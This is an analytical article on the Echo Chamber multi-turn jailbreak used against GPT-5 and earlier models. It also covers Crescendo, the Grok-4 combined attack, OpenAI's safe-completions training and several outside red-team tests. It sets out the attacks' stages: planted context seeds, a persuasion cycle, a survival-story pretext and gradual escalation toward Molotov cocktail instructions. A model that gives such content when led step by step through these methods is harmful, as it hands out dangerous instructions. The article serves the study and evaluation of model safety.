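# NeuralTrust's Echo Chamber Jailbreak of GPT-5

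## The Echo Chamber attack before GPT-5, June and July 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5, a large language model, on 7 August 2025. A day later, *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) reported that NeuralTrust, a security company from Barcelona, had used a short conversation in the form of a story to get the model to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. According to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025), a second firm also announced a successful attack, just as OpenAI and Microsoft were praising the model's safety.

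NeuralTrust's method, Echo Chamber, was about six weeks old by then, and the company had already tried it on several other models.

### Jailbreaks, safety training and filters

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent. Developers try to prevent it with safety training and filters. With safety training, they train the model further until it refuses certain requests, so the same network both refuses and answers. A filter is a separate program that can check the user's message before it reaches the model or the model's reply before it reaches the user. The second kind, called an output check, checks the reply regardless of what the user asked.

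A model can fail to refuse a request while a separate filter still blocks its output. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) reports this for two of its tasks on Google's Gemini Pro. The model wrote the forbidden text, and a filter in Google's chat service then blocked it. When the researchers used the developer interface, without that filter, they received the text.

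Many input filters are single-turn filters, which judge each message without the conversation before it. The model, however, receives the whole conversation so far at every turn (one user message and the model's reply to it), including its own earlier answers. This accumulated text is its context. If a user asks only for more detail on an earlier paragraph, the message names no subject, so a single-turn filter has no reason to block it, but the model still has that paragraph in its context.

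### Crescendo

In April 2024, Russinovich and his co-authors at Microsoft published Crescendo, an attack that exploits this gap. It is a multi-turn jailbreak, which spreads a request over several messages so that no single one states it in full. The user starts with a general, harmless question about the subject, then repeatedly refers back to the model's answers and asks for slightly more, until the model writes something it would have refused if asked directly.

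Microsoft explained in a security post at the time that its standard filter could not detect an intent to jailbreak, because no message was a threat on its own. The model had little to detect either, since each request made only a small addition to something it had just written. Microsoft also found that passing more of the conversation to its existing detectors, without improving them, significantly weakened Crescendo. It gave no figure for this result, though it is the most direct early evidence that checking messages one at a time was part of the problem.

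Russinovich and colleagues tried to measure how much the build-up matters. On Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, they used three requests leading to a paragraph containing a swear word: a general history of swearing, a history of the one word, and then the paragraph. With all three in order, the estimated chance of compliance was 99.9%. Without the first request, it fell to 17.3%. When they kept all three but named the word in the last request instead of referring back to it, the chance dropped below 1%. The effect is very large, but this is one example on one model, and the estimate rests on whether the reply began with a word typical of agreement or of refusal.

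Their paper also shows how much the attack success rate depends on what one counts. The rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which a judge rules that the model gave the forbidden content. An automated version of Crescendo, run ten times on each of 50 tasks, succeeded against GPT-4 in 56.2% of attempts on average. If a task counts as broken when any one of its ten runs succeeded, the rate for the same experiment is 98%. A demonstration also needs only one success, so it doesn't show how often attempts succeed.

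### How Echo Chamber works

Ahmad Alobaid, a researcher at NeuralTrust, told SecurityWeek that he had stumbled on the attack during routine tests and at first thought something was wrong (*New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease*). NeuralTrust published the attack on 23 June 2025 in *Echo Chamber*.

The attacker settles on a goal and keeps it out of the conversation. The early messages plant suggestive material, which NeuralTrust calls "poisonous seeds", to bring the subject into the context without a request the model would refuse. Placing material early in a conversation so that it shapes later replies is known as context poisoning. The attacker also plants "steering seeds". *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference more clearly than the original post does. According to the paper, poisonous seeds concern the harmful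 subject, while steering seeds push the model towards a form, such as an essay, a story or a manual. Without steering, the model may carry on in a harmless direction.

Next the attacker asks the model to expand on its own words. From then on, the model supplies the risky material and the attacker only has to refer to it. The attacker then picks the part of the reply closest to the goal and ignores the rest. NeuralTrust calls the remaining stage the persuasion cycle. The attacker keeps asking for elaboration, and each reply provides more specific text to refer to. The loop ends when the model produces the content the attacker wants, the model refuses, or the system cuts off the conversation.

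Each stage is defined by its purpose, and a single turn can cover several. Alobaid and colleagues combine the first three in one message in their own example, and most successes in the June test came within one to three turns. This somewhat weakens the claim that Echo Chamber exposes a flaw in filters that check messages in isolation. When the attack succeeded in one turn, such a filter would have had the whole attack as input, so missing history cannot explain the failure.

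In The Hacker News' *Echo Chamber Jailbreak Tricks LLMs*, Alobaid said that Crescendo steers the conversation from the start, while Echo Chamber leaves gaps for the model to complete and then steers using only the model's own replies. The two methods differ less than this suggests, because Crescendo also builds on the model's replies. Russinovich and colleagues had already attributed Crescendo's success to how closely models attend to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. The remaining difference is mostly in who raises the subject. A Crescendo user asks openly about something related to the goal, while an Echo Chamber user leaves hints for the model to connect.

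Alobaid and colleagues propose that the attack works because of "consistency bias", a tendency of models to stay in line with what they have already written. This resembles the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. Neither the June post nor the later paper tests this explanation separately.

The nearest test concerns Crescendo. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues studied five successful Crescendo conversations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and on a version of it with extra training against jailbreaks. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless replies by the model's internal activity, then applied it to the last, forbidden reply in each conversation. The more of the preceding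 conversation they kept, the less of that reply the classifier tended to mark as harmful. So far, this fits the consistency explanation well enough.

But Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted the whole conversation into one user message, so that nothing marked the earlier answers as the model's own. The results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. If the model were holding to its own statements, it should matter who made them, and apparently it hardly does. Hiding the earlier answers from the model changed the classifier's output in some conversations and made little difference in others. A simpler explanation is that a conversation without openly harmful requests makes the next step look ordinary, whoever wrote it. In that case, getting the model to write the text is mainly a convenience, though an important one, because the attacker does not have to know the text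 beforehand or type it where a filter would read it. The researchers studied only Crescendo, so applying this explanation to Echo Chamber is a guess, but a reasonable one given how much the two attacks share.

The same study found that single-turn defences carry over poorly to multi-turn attacks. In earlier work, extra training had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks on the hardened model to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo succeeded against that model in 54.2% of attempts, compared with 64.2% for the ordinary model. The Molotov task was an exception, where hardening cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1%.

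### The June 2025 test

NeuralTrust tested Echo Chamber on eight content categories adapted from the Crescendo paper. It reported success above 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, about 80% for misinformation and self-harm, and above 40% for profanity and illegal activity. An attempt counted as a success if the model gave harmful, restricted or policy-violating content without a refusal or a warning. NeuralTrust does not say who judged the attempts, and it concedes that some successes were false positives, with ambiguous or incomplete text. It also tells the attacker to abandon a conversation if the model resists the first seeds, but does not say whether abandoned conversations count as failures.

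The Molotov cocktail, which NeuralTrust used as its example in June and again for GPT-5, falls under illegal activity in the list by Russinovich and colleagues, next to methamphetamine and botulinum toxin. The company's best-known demonstration therefore comes from one of the two categories in which its attack worked least often. That makes this one success somewhat more impressive, but a poor guide to how often the attack works. In a press release of 26 June, NeuralTrust (2025) claimed a rate above 90% for categories including "illegal instructions", although its own post reports only "above 40%" for illegal activity.

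NeuralTrust reports 200 attempts per model, but its stated design of two steering seeds, eight categories and ten attempts for each combination gives 160. It also refers to "two leading LLMs" when describing the test, while its summary names five: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano from OpenAI, and Gemini-2.5-flash and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite from Google. The summary already named all five the next day, when Narayanan (2025), in *Security of AI*, copied it to a university mailing list. SecurityWeek reported 200 attempts for each of the five. Depending on which statements are correct, the whole test comprised between 320 and 1,000 attempts.

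These limitations make the percentages rough, but they don't mean that the attack failed. With 20 attempts per category on each model, a measured success rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 64% (95% confidence interval).

A bigger weakness is the lack of any comparison, although NeuralTrust had run Crescendo on the same eight categories a month earlier. *Crescendo Attacks* (2025) reports that Crescendo succeeded every time for pornography, sexism and violence on GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, two of the five models in the June summary. Models resisted more on illegal activity, self-harm and profanity. These results are hard to reconcile with the June post's description of its four best categories as some of "the most tightly guarded". They look more like categories in which almost any patient attack would have worked. Some of the tasks are also mild. The violence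 task in the Crescendo list that NeuralTrust adapted is a story in which one man cuts another with a knife.

NeuralTrust also has a commercial interest, since it sells products meant to detect such attacks. In its press release, the company said it had already built Echo Chamber into two of them.

### Grok-4

xAI released Grok-4 on 9 July 2025, and two days later NeuralTrust reported a jailbreak, again with the Molotov cocktail as the goal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*, the first seeds were too direct and triggered the model's safeguards. Milder seeds started the persuasion cycle and the replies moved closer to the goal, but then Echo Chamber stalled. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* (2025) quotes NeuralTrust as saying that the cycle "wasn't sufficient on its own". The researchers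 switched to Crescendo, which reached the goal in two more turns.

They then made the switch to Crescendo part of the method, triggered by a check for lack of progress. Alobaid told TechTalks, in *Jailbreaking Grok-4* (2025), that single attacks often follow patterns that models have already learned to guard against, and that a combination opens a path the developer may not have defended. That may be right. The case is also evidence that Echo Chamber alone did not work reliably against a new model, although in one run Grok-4 gave the harmful reply in a single turn, before Crescendo was used.

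NeuralTrust reported success rates for the combined attack of 67% for the Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin, three objectives that it picked by hand from the Crescendo paper. SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine and TechTalks all repeat the percentages, but neither they nor NeuralTrust's current page on the case gives the number of attempts. If the percentages are rounded in the ordinary way, they could represent as little as two successes in three attempts, one in two, and three in ten. If each objective had the same number of attempts, there must have been at least 30 per objective.

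Pignati (2025), *Grok-4 Jailbreak*, is still dated 11 July 2025, but NeuralTrust updated the text in October 2026, and it now cites surveys from that year. The three rates match the press reports of July 2025. Other details do not appear in those reports, including that the researchers tested by hand through xAI's developer interface and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation). One claim is now stronger, as Pignati writes that Crescendo succeeded within two turns in every case where Echo Chamber had gained a foothold. In the July 2025 wording that SecurityWeek quotes, it "typically" did so, and in the remaining cases the model recognised the intent and refused.

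## The jailbreak of GPT-5 reported on 8 August 2025

### What OpenAI released

The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 was a system of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, calls the fast model that answers most questions gpt-5-main and the slower reasoning model for harder problems gpt-5-thinking. A reasoning model works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI says a router chooses between the two based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and the user's explicit requests, such as "think hard", but does not list risk as a criterion.

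Developers pick a model themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), gpt-5 in the developer interface was the reasoning model, and gpt-5-chat-latest was the non-reasoning model from ChatGPT. NeuralTrust attacked gpt-5-chat, so it tested the fast model without the router. This should be the model called gpt-5-main in the system card, since OpenAI describes only one full-size non-reasoning model in ChatGPT.

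The jailbreak is therefore not direct evidence about gpt-5-thinking, although headlines referred only to GPT-5. The model tested still handled most of ChatGPT's questions. Repeating the test exactly would now be difficult because *GPT-5 Chat*, the model's page in OpenAI's developer documentation, lists no dated version, only the name gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI has marked as deprecated.

### Safe-completions

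With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed how it trains models to handle dangerous requests. Earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. A user who hides the purpose of a request well enough can therefore get a full answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows this with two requests to o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. Both asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

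OpenAI's new method, safe-completions, judges the reply instead. Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives each request with the relevant safety policy and writes its reasoning and an answer. Another model filters out the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone. It learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

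The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. Two scoring models rate each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is their product:

*r = h × s*

A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting something safe. In an invented example, complete instructions for a weapon might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and so get a reward of 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but hardly helpful, and might get 0.1. A general explanation with safe alternatives might get 0.6. A reply that goes slightly too far, scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, would get 0.45. That is more than the bare refusal but less than the safe explanation, so the method relies on the model finding the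 safe explanation.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity accordingly. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the reply would amount to "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not highly actionable guidance. Intent still matters when the user openly states a wish to do harm, in which case the model should refuse to give even general information.

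OpenAI expected safe-completions to work better against hidden intent. Instructions for making a weapon are the same whether the user poses as an engineer or a novelist, so a disguise should gain the user little if the reward depends on the reply. Yuan and colleagues describe jailbreaks that hide a harmful goal behind a legitimate pretext and then push the model from general discussion to specifics, and they present safe-completions as a way to discourage such attacks. In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI claimed "stronger robustness to ambiguous intent". NeuralTrust's attack a day later closely fits the pattern Yuan and colleagues describe.

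The evidence for the method was fairly good, but it came from other models. Yuan and colleagues tested models on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests (those with a possible legitimate or harmful purpose) and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful. In a separate comparison on illegal activity, human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies as safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

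Those two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the researchers also trained a smaller pair that differed only in safety training. The safe-completions version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity.

All four are reasoning models. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a plain-language summary of the paper, confirms that the company used the method in "both reasoning and chat models", but it also gives results only for GPT-5 Thinking. The first training stage teaches a model to reason about the policy before answering, and a chat model that answers at once cannot do this in the same way. It is therefore hard to judge from the paper how much of the improvement carried over to gpt-5-chat.

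### How the story worked

NeuralTrust had used Echo Chamber followed by Crescendo against Grok-4. Martí Jordà replaced Crescendo with a story for GPT-5. CSO Online's *GPT-5 jailbroken hours after launch using ‘Echo Chamber’ and Storytelling exploit* adds that NeuralTrust used the combination right away. The case therefore does not show whether Echo Chamber alone would have been enough.

*Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* (Çelebi, 2025) describes three user turns. In the first, the user asked the model for sentences containing a few given words, which introduced a survival theme and included the weapon's name. The model wrote harmless bits of narrative. In the second, the user asked it to expand one of them, and the result was still harmless. In the third, the user asked for practical detail, presented as something the characters needed to survive. The model then wrote a more technical,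 step-by-step description within the story.

The story gives the model a reason to keep adding detail. Asking for more detail in a story looks less suspicious than asking directly for more detail about a weapon. Jordà attributes the success to "consistency pressure". Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak* quotes him as saying that the model tries to stay consistent with "the already-established story world".

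This is NeuralTrust's general explanation for Echo Chamber, and the same doubt applies here, because the model may have treated the last request as an ordinary request for a longer, more vivid story. Jordà's post does not include a test that could distinguish between the two explanations.

The method also includes a check for stalled progress. If the conversation stalls, the attacker changes the story's stakes or point of view and continues without revealing the purpose. In the Grok-4 case, a similar check triggered the switch to Crescendo. The three turns that Çelebi describes all make progress, so they don't show the check in use or whether it helps.

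It is also unclear how far storytelling is a separate technique. NeuralTrust calls it "distinct but complementary" in the current version of the post, which the company updated in October 2026. But in the later paper by Alobaid and colleagues, a story is one of the forms that Echo Chamber's steering seeds can push a model towards. On that definition, the GPT-5 attack is close to ordinary Echo Chamber with a particular choice of steering seed. The distinction would matter if either Echo Chamber or the story accounted for most of the attack's success. The post doesn't show whether one did, because NeuralTrust did not report a run with the story and without Echo Chamber.

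Jordà reports that progress was strongest when the story emphasised "urgency, safety, and survival", and that this encouraged the model to elaborate "helpfully" within the plot. This is plausible, because a character in danger gives the model a sympathetic reason to provide practical information, and OpenAI had trained it to be as helpful as safety allowed. But "strongest" implies a comparison with stories that worked less well, and Jordà does not say how many he tried or what happened in them.

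### One successful instance

The post reports one objective, which NeuralTrust tested by hand, and one "successful instance observed". It does not give the number of failed attempts. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* quotes the company as referring to "controlled trials against gpt-5-chat", but the post describes no controls and no series of trials. The current version of the post has a methodology section that names hate speech and "procedural harmful information" as further targets, but it gives no GPT-5 results for them.

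One success gives very little information about the success rate unless the number of attempts is known. If NeuralTrust succeeded on its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. One success in ten attempts would give an interval of about 0.3% to 45%, and one in twenty would give about 0.1% to 25%. These intervals assume independent attempts with the same method, so they don't apply if a researcher adjusts the wording after each failure. An attack that works only one time in twenty would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

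The jailbreak shows that gpt-5-chat can give such instructions, but OpenAI never claimed it couldn't. If human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies to requests about illegal activity as safe, they rated about 10% as unsafe. Those requests came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so a failure under deliberate attack is not surprising.

The post also doesn't include a direct request for the same instructions. NeuralTrust asserts on its current page that the model would have refused one, and Infosecurity Magazine likewise reports that GPT-5's guardrails can block direct requests. This is probably true for a Molotov cocktail, which is one of the most familiar tests in the field. Still, the comparison would have taken only one message, and without it the post cannot show how much the three-turn build-up added. Asking for the whole story in a single message would also have helped, by separating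 the effect of fiction from the effect of several turns.

Outsiders cannot check the quality of the instructions either, because the published screenshot was sanitised, according to CSO Online. Sanitising it was responsible, but it leaves NeuralTrust as the only judge of its own success. SecurityWeek quotes NeuralTrust as calling the result a "step-by-step manual", while Çelebi describes a more technical passage within a story. Under OpenAI's policy, whether a reply is a violation depends on whether it is a manual or a vivid but vague scene. Because outsiders cannot tell which this was, the case can neither support nor undermine the claim that safe-completions makes failures less severe.

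I would not, however, conclude that the jailbreak was a fluke.

Within 24 hours of GPT-5's release, Tenable, another security company, reported getting the same kind of instructions from it with a Crescendo-type attack. OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed NeuralTrust's result. It did not immediately respond to CSO Online, and Çelebi reported on 12 August that, according to a NeuralTrust spokesperson, the company had contacted OpenAI and received no answer. NeuralTrust now says on its page that it disclosed the results to OpenAI before publication, but in Çelebi's article, four days after the post appeared, its head of growth was still offering to share the findings.

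The choice of objective limits what can be concluded from the jailbreak's success. SecurityWeek calls the Molotov cocktail "a common test to prove a jailbreak". It is convenient because models are supposed to refuse the request and readers can recognise the answer. But the weapon is crude and descriptions of it are easy to find without a language model, so the reply gave a would-be attacker little practical help.

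CSO Online describes the Molotov cocktail as a stand-in for any illicit or harmful output. NeuralTrust's results for Grok-4 count somewhat against this, since it reported lower success rates for methamphetamine and a toxin. OpenAI also protected some subjects more heavily than others. It had added separate monitoring for biological weapons to its reasoning models, so a jailbreak for a Molotov cocktail is weak evidence that one would work for biological weapons.

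### What failed

In a passage that SecurityWeek quotes, NeuralTrust wrote that its proof of concept exposed "a critical flaw in safety systems that screen prompts in isolation". According to Çelebi, Jordà added that filters based on keywords or intent are not enough when an attacker can poison the context gradually.

The claim about keyword filtering does not fit NeuralTrust's own example. The first message contained the weapon's name, so even a simple word-list filter that checks one message at a time could have flagged it. Such a filter would also flag messages from history students and novelists, so a developer might reasonably decide not to block flagged messages, but could still have used the flag to check the replies more carefully. Infosecurity Magazine reports that keyword filtering "was ineffective", but NeuralTrust describes no run in which a keyword filter was in place and missed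 the attack.

The claim about intent is stronger, because none of the three messages states a harmful purpose. The last message does not itself name the weapon, so a single-turn filter would have had little basis for blocking it.

But such a filter probably did not apply to this conversation. The real-time monitoring that OpenAI describes in the system card first looks for content related to biology, then passes any matches to a second model that decides whether the reply is safe to show. It covers gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version, so it would not cover a conversation with gpt-5-chat, and a Molotov cocktail is not a biology topic. As far as OpenAI's documentation shows, the main obstacle was the model's own safety training, and the model had the entire conversation as input, including the weapon's name.

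So the model failed mostly in judgement. It did not recognise where the conversation was going, and it included operational detail in its last reply. The second failure is more significant, because safe-completions should have made the first less important. Even if the model took the story at face value, it could have described the scene without usable instructions. If the instructions were as explicit as NeuralTrust reports, an output check might also have caught the last reply without reading any earlier message. This example is therefore not enough to show that safety checks need to read whole conversations.

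TechTalks' *‘Echo chamber’ jailbreak attack bypasses GPT-5’s new safety system* (2025) argues that the attack exploited the nuance of safe-completions itself, because a model that looks for a helpful answer to an ambiguous request is easier to mislead than one that simply refuses. The argument has some merit, since the reward is higher for a helpful reply than for a bare refusal, even when the helpful reply is slightly unsafe. But the reward for clearly unsafe instructions is zero, however innocent the request looks. NeuralTrust had also reported success with Echo Chamber against GPT-4o, which predates the new method, and against models from Google and xAI, so the weakness evidently does not depend on safe-completions. OpenAI could have tested whether the method reduced or worsened the weakness by running the same conversation on the smaller pair of models from its paper, which differ only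 in their safety training.

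## Other tests of GPT-5 in its first week, and OpenAI's own results

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI had tested GPT-5 against jailbreaks before the release, and it published the results in the system card. The main test, StrongReject, takes a request that the model should not fulfil and inserts a known jailbreak into it. Language models acting as graders then check each reply against OpenAI's policy. The score is the share of replies that they do not rate as unsafe, so a perfect score is 1. OpenAI compared each GPT-5 model with its predecessor:

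| Model | Illicit activity and non-violent crime | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| o3 | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.934 | 0.948 |
| GPT-4o | 0.937 | 0.955 |

In OpenAI's tests of known jailbreaks, gpt-5-main failed on 6.6% of illicit requests and gpt-5-thinking on 0.5%. The faster gpt-5-main, which answered most questions in ChatGPT, did slightly worse than GPT-4o in three of the four categories tested. OpenAI called this "close to parity".

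StrongReject uses jailbreaks that are fixed in advance, so it is not a good test of attacks like NeuralTrust's. Someone using Crescendo or Echo Chamber reads each reply before choosing the next message.

A second OpenAI test is closer to the Echo Chamber attack. It used deliberately difficult conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, most of them with several turns. gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers judged its sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. It did significantly better on illicit requests, both violent and non-violent, and OpenAI credits safe-completions for this.

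This is the best evidence that the new training helped the fast model, since the illicit categories are the closest to a request for a Molotov cocktail. But gpt-5-main and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training, so OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven.

The failure rate was still high after this improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, gives results for the version of ChatGPT's default chat model dated 15 August, a week after NeuralTrust's report. That version scored 0.782 in the violent illicit category, meaning the graders rated about 22% of its replies as unsafe. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. An update on 3 October raised the violent illicit score to 0.834 and the StrongReject score for illicit requests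 from 0.926 to 0.957.

### Testers with early access

OpenAI also gave outside groups access to gpt-5-thinking before release for red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The Microsoft AI Red Team spent several weeks on the model, with more than 70 Microsoft experts taking part. An automated tool brought the total to almost a million adversarial conversations. The team found the model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks. Multi-turn attacks tailored to the model "may occasionally succeed", but they took a lot of effort and generally produced only moderately harmful output.

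OpenAI acknowledged in its safety document, a day before NeuralTrust's report, that multi-turn attacks could work even on the stronger model. The document does not give a success rate for these attacks, although a test of that size must have produced one.

Microsoft also repeated the finding in broader terms. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* quotes a launch-day Microsoft post in which Sarah Bird, the company's chief product officer of responsible AI, said the red team's tests put "GPT-5" among the safest models OpenAI had made. The system card makes this claim only for gpt-5-thinking. Someone who read only Microsoft's post would reasonably have assumed that the claim covered the chat model too.

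Other early testers concentrated on biological weapons, the subject that OpenAI guarded most heavily. Testers on a platform run by the red-teaming company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples, found that its output monitor would have blocked 58 of them, and attributed the other two to errors in its grading. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had more information about the safeguards than ordinary attackers do, found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's own refusals. One of them also evaded every other safeguard. OpenAI said it was patching this one, and that an attacker developing it would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban.

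These results concern a different model and subject from NeuralTrust's, but they show that skilled testers could sometimes get through OpenAI's strongest defences. A jailbreak of a weaker model on a less protected subject is therefore not very surprising.

### Tenable's four questions

Tenable's jailbreak had the same objective as NeuralTrust's and took four questions. It was a form of Crescendo. The user posed as a history student and asked first about the weapon's history, then about practical details.

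This suggests that Echo Chamber was not needed to jailbreak GPT-5. Crescendo had been public for 16 months, and Tenable's user raised the subject openly instead of planting hints for the model to connect. If that was enough, the hidden seeds and the story in NeuralTrust's attack may have contributed little. Both attacks used a harmless pretext and gradually asked for more detail, and either of these could explain most of their success.

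Tenable's report has the same weaknesses as NeuralTrust's. It shows one successful conversation, does not give the number of failed attempts, and includes no direct request for comparison. It also refers to the model only as GPT-5 or "ChatGPT-5", so it is unclear whether the fast model or the reasoning model answered.

Two separate companies jailbroke GPT-5 within a day, so NeuralTrust's success is unlikely to have been a fluke. But the two successes don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other people tried that day and failed, and a security company that failed would have had little reason to publish a post about it.

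### SPLX's thousand attacks

*GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), from SPLX, which sells automated red teaming, reports scores rather than a single conversation. The scores come from more than 1,000 attack scenarios under each of three conditions: no system prompt, a basic system prompt with generic safety instructions, and a "hardened" system prompt written by SPLX's own product.

The security category covers jailbreaks, attempts to reach sensitive data, and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override the developer's. Safety covers harmful content and potential misuse. Business alignment measures whether the model keeps to its assigned job, for example by refusing unrelated tasks and not promoting a competitor. Higher scores are better:

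| System prompt | Model | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| None | GPT-4o | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| Basic | GPT-5 | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| Basic | GPT-4o | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| Hardened | GPT-5 | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| Hardened | GPT-4o | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

SPLX concluded from the first row that GPT-5 without a system prompt was "nearly unusable for enterprise", and this phrase made the headlines. The row is partly unfair to GPT-5, because a model gets business rules from its system prompt and can hardly pass a test of following them without one. GPT-4o scored zero on the same test.

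The hardened prompt also fell short of the claim in SPLX's post that it "brings GPT-5 to enterprise-grade safety levels". Compared with the basic prompt, it raised the scores for security and business alignment but lowered the safety score from 57.15 to 51.57 and the overall score from 57 to 55. The United Nations University, which restated the overall scores as failure rates, also noted that the hardened prompt did slightly worse.

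SPLX does not explain how it calculates the overall score. In a fourth category, hallucination and trustworthiness, GPT-5 scored 100 with either prompt. A simple average of the four categories would put the hardened prompt ahead, at about 69 to 61. If the overall score is a weighted average, safety must make up at least two-thirds of it to produce the published figures.

Even more strangely, GPT-4o's security score fell from 81.95 to 52.37 when SPLX added basic safety instructions. Adding a system prompt may make some attacks possible by giving attackers something to extract or override, but the same change raised GPT-5's score from 2.26 to 43.27. SPLX doesn't comment on either result, which makes the security scores hard to interpret.

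SPLX's post also does not specify whether "GPT-5" was the reasoning model or the chat model. It describes the basic prompt inconsistently, first as a generic layer of instructions and later as "OpenAI's internal prompt layer". Only a test with OpenAI's prompt would show how well ChatGPT's own instructions work.

I would therefore put little weight on the individual scores. Comparing the two models under the same prompt is more useful, and GPT-4o scored higher overall in all three conditions. GPT-4o also scored higher than gpt-5-main in OpenAI's StrongReject results, though by a fraction of a percentage point on illicit requests. SPLX's gap on safety was 37 points with the basic prompt.

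SPLX also reported that GPT-5 complied with a harmful request whose text had been disguised, an attack that needs no build-up over several turns.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI answered journalists' questions about these reports in general terms. When CyberScoop asked about SPLX's research, a spokesperson said OpenAI had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject and was "continually improving safeguards" against exploits such as jailbreaks. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, which covers all three companies' reports, quotes nearly the same statement. OpenAI did not dispute a particular result in either response.

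The StrongReject results only partly rebut SPLX's findings and do not apply to NeuralTrust's or Tenable's, because StrongReject does not measure attacks that adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI's tests on multi-turn conversations are more relevant, and they showed that the fast model had improved at handling illicit requests.

Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Microsoft had "probably" run a very specific set of tests that were not relevant to industry. That understates their testing, since Microsoft alone covered 18 areas of harm. His criticism applies more to StrongReject than to the red teaming.

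NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX all sell protection against the weaknesses they reported. Tenable ends its post by recommending its own product, and SPLX ends with an offer of a free test. OpenAI and Microsoft had the opposite interest because both were selling access to GPT-5.

### Tests by organisations with nothing to sell

Wired's *OpenAI Designed GPT-5 to Be Safer. It Still Outputs Gay Slurs*, published within about a week of the release, also found some of the model's guardrails easy to get around. More informative tests followed that autumn.

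NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports the largest test to give separate results for GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5-mini. Journalists asked an innocuous question, added a fixed jailbreak text and then made a request that the model should refuse. GPT-5 refused in all 20 attempts, while GPT-5-mini complied 49% of the time and the older o4-mini 93% of the time. OpenAI's two open models, which anyone can download, complied in 243 of 250 attempts (97.2%).

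GPT-5 did well, but 20 tests are not many. With no failures in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 0% to about 17%. A model that fails 6.6% of the time, as gpt-5-main did on StrongReject's illicit requests, would pass 20 independent tests about a quarter of the time. The journalists also used one fixed jailbreak, so they did not test whether a persistent user could have persuaded GPT-5 to comply.

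ChatGPT automatically switched free users to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, so the product's safety depended partly on a model that was much easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.

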